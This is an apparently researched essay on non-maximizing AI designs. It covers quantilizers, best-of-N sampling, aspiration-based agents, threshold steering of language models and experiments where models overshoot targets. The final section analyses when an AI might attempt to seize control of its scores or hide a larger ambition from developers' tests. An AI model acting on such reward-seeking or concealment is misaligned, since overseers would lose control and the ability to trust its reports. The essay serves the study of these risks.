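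The two methods differ. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the best of N answers has a probability of N/(N + 1) of scoring at least as well as a fresh answer, or about 99.0 percent for N = 100. For the 0.01-quantilizer, the probability would be 99.5 percent, as expected from Taylor's proof that nothing scores higher under the same bound. But best-of-N stays closer to the base model as measured by KL divergence, which averages how far one distribution departs from another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an upper limit for best-of-N's divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100, compared with about 4.6 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

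Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the highest average reward any method can achieve for a given KL divergence. They tested best-of-N, with N up to 10,000, on summarizing Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every value of N, while two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short.

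This resembles Taylor's result, but a limit on KL divergence protects less well against rare disasters. An agent could raise the probability of building a maximizer from one in a million to one in ten, keep its other behavior in proportion, and have a KL divergence of only about 1.1. Best-of-100 can have a KL divergence of up to 3.6, but it can't make this change because it multiplies the probability of any behavior by at most 100. The reward in these experiments is a reward model's score, so coming close to the limit means that best-of-N raises that score efficiently, including where the score is wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage from a flawed reward model grows as developers let the system move further from the base. But their analysis assumes that errors average out across reward models, so it leaves out any bias that all the models share.

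*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, under certain conditions on the scores, true reward must follow one of four patterns as N grows: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains such patterns by the very highest scores. Correct answers may score better on average, but if the scores of incorrect answers vary more, the top score among thousands of answers will probably belong to an incorrect one. The paper offers a way to estimate this risk from the scores alone, although its method for stopping early is meant for scores that separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

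Even with a perfect scoring system, a very large N adds little. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of N answers is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations better than the mean. Raising N from 100 to 10,000 lifts this ceiling only from about 3.0 to 4.3, but makes a rare disaster up to 100 times as likely. *Privacy Without Regret* notes that with a flawed scoring system, the loss of true reward can grow roughly with the square root of N.

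A developer may keep N small, say at 100 answers, because she doesn't trust the highest scores, which is Taylor's reason, or only to save money, which is Simon's. Cheaper computing would weaken only the second reason.

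## Aspiration-based agents: aiming at a range instead of a maximum

A quantilizer avoids extreme plans because people seldom carry them out. An agent could also avoid them if overshooting its goal counted as failure. In 2017, Armstrong described a doubly bounded satisficer, which aims for an expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. A satisficer with only a lower limit has no reason to reject anything a maximizer would do, but adding an upper limit rules out plans whose expected utility is too high.

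### A satisficer with two limits

Suppose the agent wants the expected number of paperclips to be between 9 and 11. If a plain maximizer in its place could make a billion, the agent has a reason not to become one, because that would push the expected number far above 11.

A doubly bounded satisficer may still become a different kind of maximizer. Armstrong notes that in a world without uncertainty, it can turn itself into a range maximizer, whose utility is 1 if the number of paperclips is within the limits and 0 otherwise. Both agents would make nine, ten or eleven paperclips. Under uncertainty, they can behave differently. A machine that is equally likely to make 20 paperclips or none makes ten on average, which satisfies the doubly bounded satisficer but gives the range maximizer a utility of 0, because both outcomes are outside the limits. The range maximizer would also keep raising its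 chance of success, like the agent that painted the car, whereas the doubly bounded satisficer can stop once its average is within the limits.

A commenter on *Agents that don’t become maximisers* asked what would stop Armstrong's agent from gathering intelligence and resources for the same purpose. Armstrong replied that nothing would stop it, but that it wouldn't have to do so, since the expected utility already accounts for the remaining doubt.

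Sometimes no maximizer with a consistent ranking can meet the target range. In Armstrong's example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and an agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. The table lists every deterministic policy the agent could fix in advance.

| Policy | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Average |
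|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer 10, then 5, then 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| Prefer 10, then 0, then 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Prefer 5, then 10, then 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Prefer 5, then 0, then 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Prefer 0, then 10, then 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Prefer 0, then 5, then 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Prefer 0 to 5, 5 to 10, and 10 to 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Prefer 5 to 0, 10 to 5, and 0 to 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

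Only the two circular policies reach the range. The agent doesn't need them here, because it can wait until it is clear which action is gone, take 5 if it can, and otherwise toss a coin to choose between 0 and 10. But if the actions were worth 0, 4 and 11, waiting could leave it with 0 and 4, and no mix of those averages more than 4. In that case it would have a reason to rewrite itself in advance. Armstrong calls the design highly unstable and expects it to change itself into something else very quickly.

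The upper limit also does little if it is close to the best the agent can achieve. In another of Armstrong's examples, an agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks one. Picking at random averages 1/2, and always taking the higher number averages 2/3. An agent whose limits lie just on either side of 2/3 has to behave almost exactly like a plain maximizer. Limits close to 25/48 allow a policy of taking the higher number when both exceed 1/2 and otherwise picking at random, and Armstrong sees no natural utility function whose maximizer would do that. (He gives the average as 19/48, but a policy that sometimes takes the higher number and otherwise picks at random can't average less than 1/2.)

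Armstrong also admits that two limits don't rule out mixing an extreme plan with a useless one. If a plan would make a billion paperclips, an agent that carries it out with a probability of one in 100 million and otherwise does nothing will make ten on average. A commenter suggested also limiting the variance. That would exclude this gamble, whose variance is about ten billion, but not extreme measures to make sure of exactly ten paperclips.

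### Several measures and one target

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project that develops agents with goals of this kind. He co-wrote *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which describes a design that can pursue several such goals at once.

The design starts from evaluation metrics, quantities that matter for a task but that nobody necessarily wants to increase, such as the number of chairs delivered, the money spent or the temperature of a room. The user specifies an aspiration set, which contains all the acceptable combinations of expected totals. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. If o, a and c stand for oranges, apples and cost, the set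 contains every combination with

o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10

where o and a are not negative. Seven oranges and three apples for nine euros would be acceptable, but an eleventh apple would not, even if it were free.

The agent never merges the metrics into a single score. It needs no exchange rate between apples and oranges, because the user has built any trade-offs into the boundaries of the set. Tucker's motive, the lack of a common measure for two goods, could therefore be a reason to choose this design. But the set must be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable results is also acceptable. A user can't ask for ten apples or ten oranges while ruling out an average of five of each.

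To reach the set, the agent updates a target at each step. It first works out which expected totals are feasible from its current position and after each possible action. It then gives each candidate action a target and chooses among the candidates at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets fall within the current one. After acting, it observes the outcome and sets a target for what remains. It chooses these later targets so that the total, averaged over all the possible outcomes, meets the action's target.

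### Two days of ordering chairs

Suppose an agent has two days to furnish the hall and aims for an expected total of 90 to 110 chairs. On Monday it can buy 60 chairs from a dealer, or go to an auction where it will get either 100 chairs or 20, with equal probability. On Tuesday it can order 0, 40, 80 or 200 more.

Both Monday choices bring 60 chairs on average, so after either one the agent can still reach any expected total from 60 to 260 chairs, and the target is feasible. If the agent goes to the dealer, its target for Tuesday is 30 to 50 more chairs. It can order 40, which gives the hall exactly 100.

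For the auction, the middle of the target, 100, lies one fifth of the way from 60 to 260. Dima and colleagues' rule keeps this relative position, so the middle of Tuesday's target is 40, one fifth of the way from 0 to 200. The agent then aims for 30 to 50 more chairs whether the auction brought 100 or 20. If it orders 40 each time, the hall ends up with 140 chairs or 60. The average is 100, as promised, but the hall never has the right number. Their general scheme would also permit a target of 0 after a good auction and 80 after a bad one, which would give the hall 100 chairs either way.

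The agent could also take an extreme action on Tuesday. With one metric, the method lets the agent pick any action first. If that action misses the target, the agent randomizes between it and a second action that misses in the opposite direction, giving the first action the highest probability the target allows. If the first action is to order 200 chairs and the second is to order none, the agent orders 200 chairs a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.25 × 200 = 50.

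Heitzig and his colleagues recognize the danger of meeting an average this way. They imagine an agent that must return the earth's mean temperature to its pre-industrial level and does so, on average, by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their method avoids this when moderate actions are available and the agent selects them, so a lot depends on how the agent chooses among its available actions.

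With two or more metrics, the feasible totals form a complicated shape, and the agent works inside a simpler one, a triangle for two metrics or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner gives the expected totals from one complete policy. The agent can mix its free choice with actions that move the expected totals toward each corner.

### What the guarantee covers

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall within the aspiration set if the target is feasible. The proof applies to an agent that faces finitely many states, can always see which state it is in and never returns to a state it has left. It also assumes the agent's model of the world is correct. If the auction really brought 100 chairs only 10 percent of the time, it would bring 28 on average instead of 60, and ordering another 40 would raise the expected total only to 68.

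Solving a problem that the agent can write out in full takes a moderate amount of computation. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. After that, the time for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. Decision time can also grow with the fourth power of the number of metrics, so doubling the metrics may multiply it by about 16. For an agent acting in the real world, the number of states would be the main obstacle.

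Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable policies for the corners. In their experiments on random branching environments with two actions and two possible results at each step, the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of metrics. If the attempts pointed in completely random directions, the average number of attempts would be 2d + 1 for d metrics, or 11 for five. The experiments measured the method's speed and didn't test whether it makes an agent safer.

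There is less evidence about agents that learn. The project began by modifying reinforcement learning algorithms, but the learning caused so many problems that Heitzig switched to agents that plan with a ready-made model. The 2024 paper mentions numerical experiments in which agents learned to pursue a target for a single metric, and a corrected version from February 2025 still calls the results preliminary. An earlier method by other researchers, which learns policies for convex targets, may need 100 times as many rounds of learning to cut its error to a tenth. Dima and colleagues think their approach could need far fewer, if the pattern in their experiments holds more generally.

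### Choosing safely within the range

Usually only one plan or a few can achieve the maximum, but many can achieve a result within a target range. Designers can use this freedom to favor safer plans without missing the target. In the chair example, an agent that prefers low variance would choose the dealer over the auction.

Dima and colleagues also suggest other criteria. An agent could stay close to a default policy learned from people, much as a quantilizer does. It could also avoid states with a high "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if something inside it failed. When each action has only one possible result, disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of courses of action still open to the agent, so it is related to power in Turner's sense.

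Suppose the robot in the orchard has to bring back one piece of fruit of any kind. Taking the cherry leaves one course of action, so its disordering potential is log 1, or 0. Taking the ladder leaves two, so its disordering potential is log 2, or about 0.69. The obvious rule would be to choose the action with the lowest score, but Dima and colleagues advise against this, since an agent that minimizes an imperfect safety measure is optimizing again. They propose making an action less probable as its score g rises:

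P(a) ∝ exp(−β g(a))

The number β determines how strongly the agent avoids high scores. When β is 1, the robot is half as likely to take the ladder as the cherry, so it takes the ladder a third of the time. When β is 5, that falls to about 3 percent. If β is raised further, the robot practically minimizes disordering potential. Designers must either accept some risk that the robot takes the ladder or make it optimize strongly for a measure that may be flawed, which is the same problem they had with the original goal.

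A plausible measure can easily go wrong. Heitzig considered an agent with a week to collect 14 apples, at most six a day, and tried two simple measures meant to discourage extreme behavior. When the agent minimized the first measure, it collected six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then stopped. With the second, it did nothing for four days and had to collect six apples on each of the last two. Both measures were based only on the next step. Disordering potential covers more steps, but nobody knows which measures would work in a complicated environment.

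Heitzig accepts Turner's argument that satisficers and quantilizers tend to seek power, but doubts that it applies to agents that use safety criteria to select plans. Turner's theorems don't rule out this exception, because the robot's choice now depends on something besides the utilities of the fruits. But all the protection comes from the safety criterion. When β is 0, the robot takes the ladder half the time, even though it only has to bring back one piece of fruit.

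Planning also involves maximization, because the agent works out which totals are feasible for a single metric by calculating what a maximizer and a minimizer would achieve. It normally follows neither plan, but only the maximizer's plans would meet a target of 260 chairs. Designers could base the calculation on two more moderate policies instead, but the agent could then guarantee fewer targets.

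### Heitzig's case against optimizing

Heitzig explains why he wants aspiration-based agents in *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that he last updated in April 2024. He argues that a powerful agent can cause terrible outcomes if it optimizes an objective that doesn't match human welfare almost perfectly. He also thinks that nobody can specify welfare that precisely, since theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree. He expects highly capable agents soon, and thinks people may be unable or unwilling to keep them from becoming powerful. He concludes that people must try to prevent any powerful AI agent from optimizing any objective.

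Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give some support to the claim about imperfect objectives. They model an agent with limited resources whose goal covers only part of what the person it works for wants. Suppose a caretaker agent has ten hours to divide between repairing chairs, which its goal counts, and heating the hall, which it doesn't. If the value to the audience is the hours spent on chairs multiplied by the hours spent on heating, spending all ten on chairs is worth nothing, while spending six on chairs and four on heating is worth 24, close to the maximum of 25. Heitzig uses their model to make a similar point, that an agent which aims only for a moderate score will do less to exploit the features its goal leaves out.

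In the caretaker's case, however, the benefit depends on the agent spending the other four hours heating the hall. A target of six hours of repairs doesn't make it do so, and if it spends that time polishing door handles, the value is still zero. A range can leave resources for things nobody listed, but someone still has to provide those things.

Heitzig's conclusion is also stronger than his premises support. They show that optimizing an imperfect objective can be disastrous, not that it always is. Heitzig classes quantilizers as optimizers because they maximize a modified reward, so his conclusion would rule them out too. Yet Taylor's bound on harm doesn't require anyone to specify welfare. To exclude quantilizers, Heitzig would also have to argue that the bound is too weak or that designers can't find a safe base distribution.

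One commenter thought the real danger was any highly competent agent with the wrong goals, whether or not it optimized. He considered a world made of 10 percent paperclips and 90 percent other things people don't care about no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig answered that people might survive an agent that turned a tenth of the world into paperclips. That reply is fair if the agent leaves the rest of the world alone, but the commenter had assumed that it wouldn't. Heitzig argues that avoiding optimization is necessary for safety, but agrees that it isn't enough. He adds that nobody, human or AI, should be able to acquire too much power.

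Another commenter doubted that an agent could avoid optimizing, because one can describe any consistent agent as maximizing some utility function. Heitzig replied that such a function is trivial to construct for any deterministic program. The function can assign 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else. By that standard, even the circular policies in Armstrong's example maximize something. Heitzig objects to programs that choose their behavior by searching for a maximum, and a function constructed afterwards doesn't show that a program did this.

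The most practical objection was that an agent with a limited goal, such as making a billion paperclips, might eliminate humanity to improve its chances. Heitzig answers that users should specify a probability of success well below 100 percent. In the 2024 paper's framework, the car's owner could ask for a probability of at least 0.95 that the car ends up pink and at most 0.001 that the garage is damaged. The second condition is useful if the agent can predict the damage. But the first is only a minimum, so it still allows a probability of 0.9999.

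Heitzig's argument gives designers a reason to build agents that don't optimize. But because the argument's premises are about what people want and can't write down, they give the agent no reason to stay as its designers made it. Any such reason would have to come from the agent's target.

### When too much counts as failure

An agent that aims for an expected 90 to 110 chairs misses its target if it expects a million. The target therefore gives it a reason, which Armstrong's paperclip satisficer lacked, not to build a machine that would acquire a million chairs. It could build the machine and still meet its target only by gambling. If it would get no chairs without the machine, the probability of building it could be at most 110 in a million, or about one in 9,000.

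This reason doesn't depend on radical satisficing, because the agent doesn't rank a million chairs above 100.

If the user asks for at least 90 chairs and sets no upper limit, the agent starts out as an ordinary satisficer and would accept a million chairs. Dima and colleagues point out that its targets can shrink as it passes them from one step to the next, so that their upper ends fall below what a maximizer would achieve. The agent may then avoid maximizing in later steps, but at the start it had no reason to avoid a maximizer.

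Even a firm upper limit on chairs rules out only successor agents that would produce too many. The agent could still build a range maximizer that did whatever it took to ensure 100 chairs, or a profit maximizer that delivered 100 chairs along the way. The project's members recognize that their agent might cause others to maximize, but they have excluded a rule against this from their current scope.

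Heitzig's post includes a rough version of such a rule. Its first informal law forbids an agent from ever trying to optimize its behavior by any metric, and its third requires the agent to prevent other agents from doing so. An agent that cared about the third law would have a reason to reject every maximizing successor. But Heitzig deliberately leaves the terms undefined, and an agent that had to stop all others from optimizing might need much of the power he wants to deny it.

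An agent that aims at a range may also choose a worse option than the user could have had. A commenter on Heitzig's post said he would be annoyed if he asked for a flight under $500 and got one for $499 when an equally good one cost $400. Both prices meet the agent's target equally well, but the traveler pays $99 more than he needs to. Heitzig distinguishes optimizing, which means finding the best option, from improving, which only means replacing an option with a better one. Scores of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on improve forever without reaching 1, even if a score of 1,000 is available. An agent could therefore switch to the $400 flight without searching for the cheapest one, though its designers would have to specify which improvements to make.

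An upper limit can do more damage than a wide range. Suppose the owner of the car sets a target of 0.95 to 0.98 for the probability that it ends up pink, and the agent's only good plan succeeds with a probability of 0.99. To stay within the target, the agent has to choose a useless plan at least 1 percent of the time, which a one-sided satisficer may do but doesn't have to. If a professional were already painting the car and had a 0.99 chance of finishing, the agent would have to interfere, whereas a one-sided satisficer could leave her alone.

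Designers can avoid this by setting upper limits only on quantities that people can have too much of. The hall has 100 seats to fill, so 300 chairs would be a nuisance. Similarly, a room can be too hot and a repair can cost too much. The car's owner has no such reason to want a lower chance of a pink car. She wants to limit the damage and disruption instead, and to do that she has to know which kinds to measure.

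## Language models trained or steered with thresholds

The car's owner wants as high a chance of a pink car as she can get without too much damage. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they want answers that are as helpful as possible while being harmless enough. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) present SITAlign, a method that raises one score while keeping others above a threshold. They call this satisficing and appeal to Simon's work on how people decide.

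### Steering one token at a time

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. SITAlign changes these probabilities as the model writes, without retraining it.

At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidate tokens, has a baseline model finish the answer from each of them, and scores the results with reward models. Let H(z) be the helpfulness it expects if token z comes next, and S(z) the harmlessness. It then looks for the new probabilities that

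maximize (average H) − β × (KL divergence from the original model)

subject to (average S) ≥ threshold

The number β sets the penalty for departing from what the original model would have written. The solution has the form

new probability of z ∝ (original probability of z) × exp((H(z) + λS(z))/β)

where λ is the weight on harmlessness. If the answers would meet the threshold anyway, λ is zero. Otherwise, it is just large enough for them to meet it. Calculating λ exactly at every token would take too long, so SITAlign estimates it with an approximation.

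Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first, β is 1, and the harmlessness threshold is −12. The first token leads to answers with a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −16, and the second to answers with a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of −8. If SITAlign used only helpfulness, it would choose the first token 73 percent of the time, and the average harmlessness would be about −13.8. A λ of 1/8 makes the tokens equally likely again and brings the average to exactly −12. Half of the answers still score −16, because the threshold applies to the average, as it did for Armstrong's paperclip agent.

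### A maximizer with a minimum to meet

Chehade and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of goals.

| Dataset | Model | Goal to maximize | Goal with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humor |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the baseline model's. The win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the method's answer was at least as good. The main alternative was multi-objective decoding (MOD), which maximizes a weighted sum of the scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 percent higher than MOD's, and SITAlign still met its threshold for harmlessness, which corresponded to a win-tie rate of 50 percent. With humor as the second goal, the gain in helpfulness was about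 10 percent.

However, MOD did better on the goals that had thresholds, so some of SITAlign's advantage may come from giving harmlessness less weight. MOD might also have produced more helpful answers with a lower weight on harmlessness. When Chehade and colleagues raised SITAlign's threshold, harmlessness improved up to a point and helpfulness fell.

The formula shows that SITAlign, like MOD, maximizes a weighted sum at each step, but it calculates the weight from the threshold, whereas MOD's users have to choose one. SITAlign sets no level of helpfulness that counts as enough. Chehade and colleagues also prove limits on how far their method can fall short of the best possible solution, a shortfall that wouldn't matter if they were aiming only for good enough. SITAlign resembles Simon's factory planner, who seeks the highest pay-off that the steel supply allows. Artinger and colleagues define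 satisficing as a search without optimizing, so SITAlign doesn't qualify.

Accepting less harmlessness to gain helpfulness is at most motivated submaximization, because the designers have a reason for it. But SITAlign can also give up harmlessness without gaining any helpfulness. Suppose two tokens lead to equally helpful answers, with harmlessness scores of −11 and −2. Both meet the threshold, so λ is zero and SITAlign picks each token as often as the original model would, instead of favoring the more harmless answer.

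### What human psychology can justify

According to *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, people often optimize their main goals and only require the others to reach an acceptable level. Even if that is true, it describes how people choose, and Simon attributed their habits to limited information and computing power. SITAlign uses extra computing power to finish and score ten possible continuations for every token it writes, so a tired house hunter's reasons for stopping early don't justify its ignoring differences in harmlessness scores above −12.

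People's habits could still be evidence of what they want from a machine. If users don't care how harmless an answer is once it is harmless enough, developers lose nothing by using a threshold. But people who settle for less when they have to search may want the best of the options they already have, as Simon's firm does. A user who wouldn't search for a safer answer might well prefer the safer of two answers on the screen.

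Chehade and colleagues offer more direct evidence from a preliminary experiment. They had Zephyr-7B-β write 20 answers to each test prompt, scored the answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless. This supports a threshold of −12 only for developers who can accept that nearly one in ten of those answers may be harmful.

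Thresholds also have a practical advantage. Developers find it hard to choose weights for conflicting goals, but they can look at examples and decide which ones are acceptable. This is a good reason to design with thresholds, and it would be just as good if people always maximized.

Chehade and colleagues leave open whether thresholds reduce the damage from pushing a flawed reward too far. SITAlign is still designed to raise the helpfulness score, and a harmlessness threshold can't correct errors in that score, although the penalty for departing from the original model limits how far SITAlign can raise it. The threshold also wouldn't stop a model from writing the code for a maximizer unless that code received a low harmlessness score.

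### Running past a target

SITAlign enforces its threshold from outside the model. Developers could instead tell a model how much is enough and rely on it to stop there. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this approach in *BioBlue* with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models whose developers have since released much stronger ones. Each model did ten trials of 100 steps on each task and could see its score after every step.

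Some of the tasks required homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature. The quantity rose and fell at random, and the model chose how much to add. The model's score dropped if the quantity was too low or too high. Both models largely succeeded with one quantity, but with two independent quantities they often let one run far past its target.

In one trial, GPT-4o mini let the second quantity rise about 300 above its target by step 30. It then added 15, 20 and 25 in the next three steps and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it added 325 at step 99. The second quantity finished 10,978 above its target, while the first stayed close to its target. In another trial, the model did well for about 40 steps before it began adding too much. In a third, it brought the second quantity down from 48 above the target to 31 above,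 but then switched to adding 5 at nearly every step, and the quantity finished 131 above.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these examples to illustrate the failures and gave no total scores. In some trials the models succeeded until the end. We therefore can't tell from the examples how often such failures happen, even in these two models.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the models may be biased toward maximizing a single goal without limit. They also suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, and this explains the first trial at least as well. The model raised the second quantity by five at a time, as if continuing a series of numbers, though a model maximizing that quantity could apparently have added 325 at once. The excess also lowered its score, so the model wasn't maximizing the reward it could see. Designers couldn't rely on the target under either explanation,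 but only the first suggests that the model had the aims of a maximizer.

### Rewards with diminishing returns

In another task, the models divided ten units at each step between two goals, and each further unit counted for less. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku had given the two goals totals of 149 and 151 by step 7. From step 11 it gave all ten units to the first goal, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved results considerably, but in one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini still went from an equal split to giving everything to one goal by step 6.

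Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suggest that the cause may lie in how developers combine rewards during training. If developers simply add the rewards for two goals, Haiku's totals are as good as 615 for each goal, because both results add up to 1,230. But suppose each total is worth its square root:

√1,076 + √154 ≈ 45.2

√615 + √615 ≈ 49.6

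The even split is now better. Pihlakas and colleagues note that a 2022 paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, combined helpfulness and harmlessness linearly. They recommend diminishing returns for things people can always use more of, and a penalty for excess where too much is harmful. They also planned a test with goods that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes, since ten left shoes and one right shoe make only one pair.

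A model that learned to value things this way would still be a maximizer. Each extra unit would be worth less than the one before, but always something, so the model would never have enough. It would, however, have a reason to divide its efforts among its goals. It would also have a reason not to hand its work to a successor that cared about only one of them, because an extra unit would be worth the most for a neglected goal.

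This is still a hypothesis about training, because the *BioBlue* experiments didn't change how either model was trained. In the balancing task, the models saw scores that already had diminishing returns, but they still didn't balance the goals reliably. Training on such scores might work better.

### What a model learns from a threshold

Developers who put a threshold into a model's training objective can't assume that the model will adopt it as an aim. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticize the common belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its objective. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

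shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error arises because a model of limited size can't represent the ideal solution. Estimation error arises because developers train the model on a limited sample of the situations it will face. Optimization error arises because the training algorithm doesn't find the best version of the model. None of the three can be negative, so a model satisfies its objective perfectly only if all of them are zero, which practically never happens.

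Estimation error matters most here because it can change what the model learns to pursue. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to associate leaves with insects and then fails to recognize insects against other backgrounds. A threshold allows the same kind of mistake, though they don't discuss thresholds.

Suppose developers train the chair-buying agent with a reward of 1 for any order of at least 80 expected chairs and 0 for any other order. Supplier B is always available, and orders from B always meet the threshold. An agent that aims for 80 chairs would earn the full reward, but so would one that aims for as many chairs as possible and one that has merely learned to order from B. The reward therefore can't favor the first agent. Penalizing very large orders would count against the second agent only if it could place such orders during training.

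An agent may not learn the intended behavior even when its objective clearly favors it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. The agents also had three artificial needs, for exploring, grasping and opening things, and received a reward for relieving them. Each need started at 0.5, and the reward was the fall in the sum of the needs' squares. That sum started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so an agent could earn at most 0.75 from relieving its needs in one episode.

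Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. Their best policy was to use it once or twice and still reach the goal. On a typical layout, with the goal 17 steps away and 640 steps allowed, reaching the goal gave a reward of about 0.98, and an agent that did both could get a total reward of about 1.7. Agents without the reset learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 training runs, but agents with it did so in only 2 of 80, and their behavior stayed close to random. In one set of runs, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset was enough to make every agent solve the task.

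The agents with a capped reward didn't collect it and then get on with their work, nor did they stop. They were tiny networks, so the numbers can't be carried over to language models, but the experiment shows that an agent can fail to learn the policy its reward favors. The cap did limit what an agent could gain from satisfying its needs, and Metoyer checked on 200 sampled layouts that reaching the goal still yielded more reward, but the learning algorithm failed to find the better policy.

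Maier and colleagues want developers to limit optimization itself, for example by ending training early or restricting model size. They rely on recent theorems suggesting that optimizing a proxy further, such as by using a very large N in best-of-N sampling, can make the real results worse if extreme errors in the proxy are more common than extreme successes at the real goal. The theorems cover only certain probability distributions. Maier and colleagues argue that extreme errors are likely to outnumber extreme successes in general-purpose AI, and that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization becomes harmful.

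Their argument supports caution, but it is weaker as a guide to action. Errors may be small even if they are never exactly zero, and developers who can't tell where the danger begins can't tell how early to stop training. Even if developers stop early and settle for a good enough model, that model may still act to maximize its score.

### Wants that developers could satisfy

If training can give a model aims that nobody chose, some of those aims may be easy to satisfy. The main example in the 2026 proposal to satisfy such preferences is a drive to score well. Following the proposal would have removed Sally's reason to become a maximizer.

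Under the proposal, developers would give an AI with such a drive a high score as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. They might add a small bonus for good work. The score needn't affect the model that people use, because developers could apply it to a separate copy.

Suppose the AI values a top score at 1 and a score of zero at 0, and developers reliably give it a score it values at 0.99. If a failed attempt to seize control of its scores would leave it with zero, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. But this protection depends on the AI trusting the developers. If it thinks they have only a 50 percent chance of keeping their promise, cooperating is worth 0.495, and the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 49.5 percent.

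The calculation assumes that a high score on one task is nearly everything the AI wants. A model that learned from scores between 0 and 1 might want a good score on the present task, but it might also want to collect as many high scores as possible, forever. Developers could test this by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something better, and raising the payment until the AI accepts it. But an AI that didn't trust them, or that wanted to hide a larger ambition, might not answer honestly.

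So far there is little evidence that AI systems have wants of this kind. Some models show signs of seeking reward, but much of the case rests on comparisons with hungry people and dogs. In two informal trials of the proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having any preferences to satisfy, though in one it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. Neither trial tested whether a satisfied model behaves better than an unsatisfied one.

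Meeting an AI's easily satisfied preferences could also make things worse. Once developers had satisfied its strong drive to score well, the AI might act mainly on a weaker drive for power. Or it might become lazy, and training it to work harder might then stop it from being content with what had satisfied it before.

If the proposal's assumption is correct, such an AI would be more like Slote's worker than any of the designed satisficers. It would forgo further reward because it already had what it wanted, so developers wouldn't have to give it a threshold or argue that choosing something worse is rational. But they would be relying on contentment they hadn't designed and could check only in limited ways.
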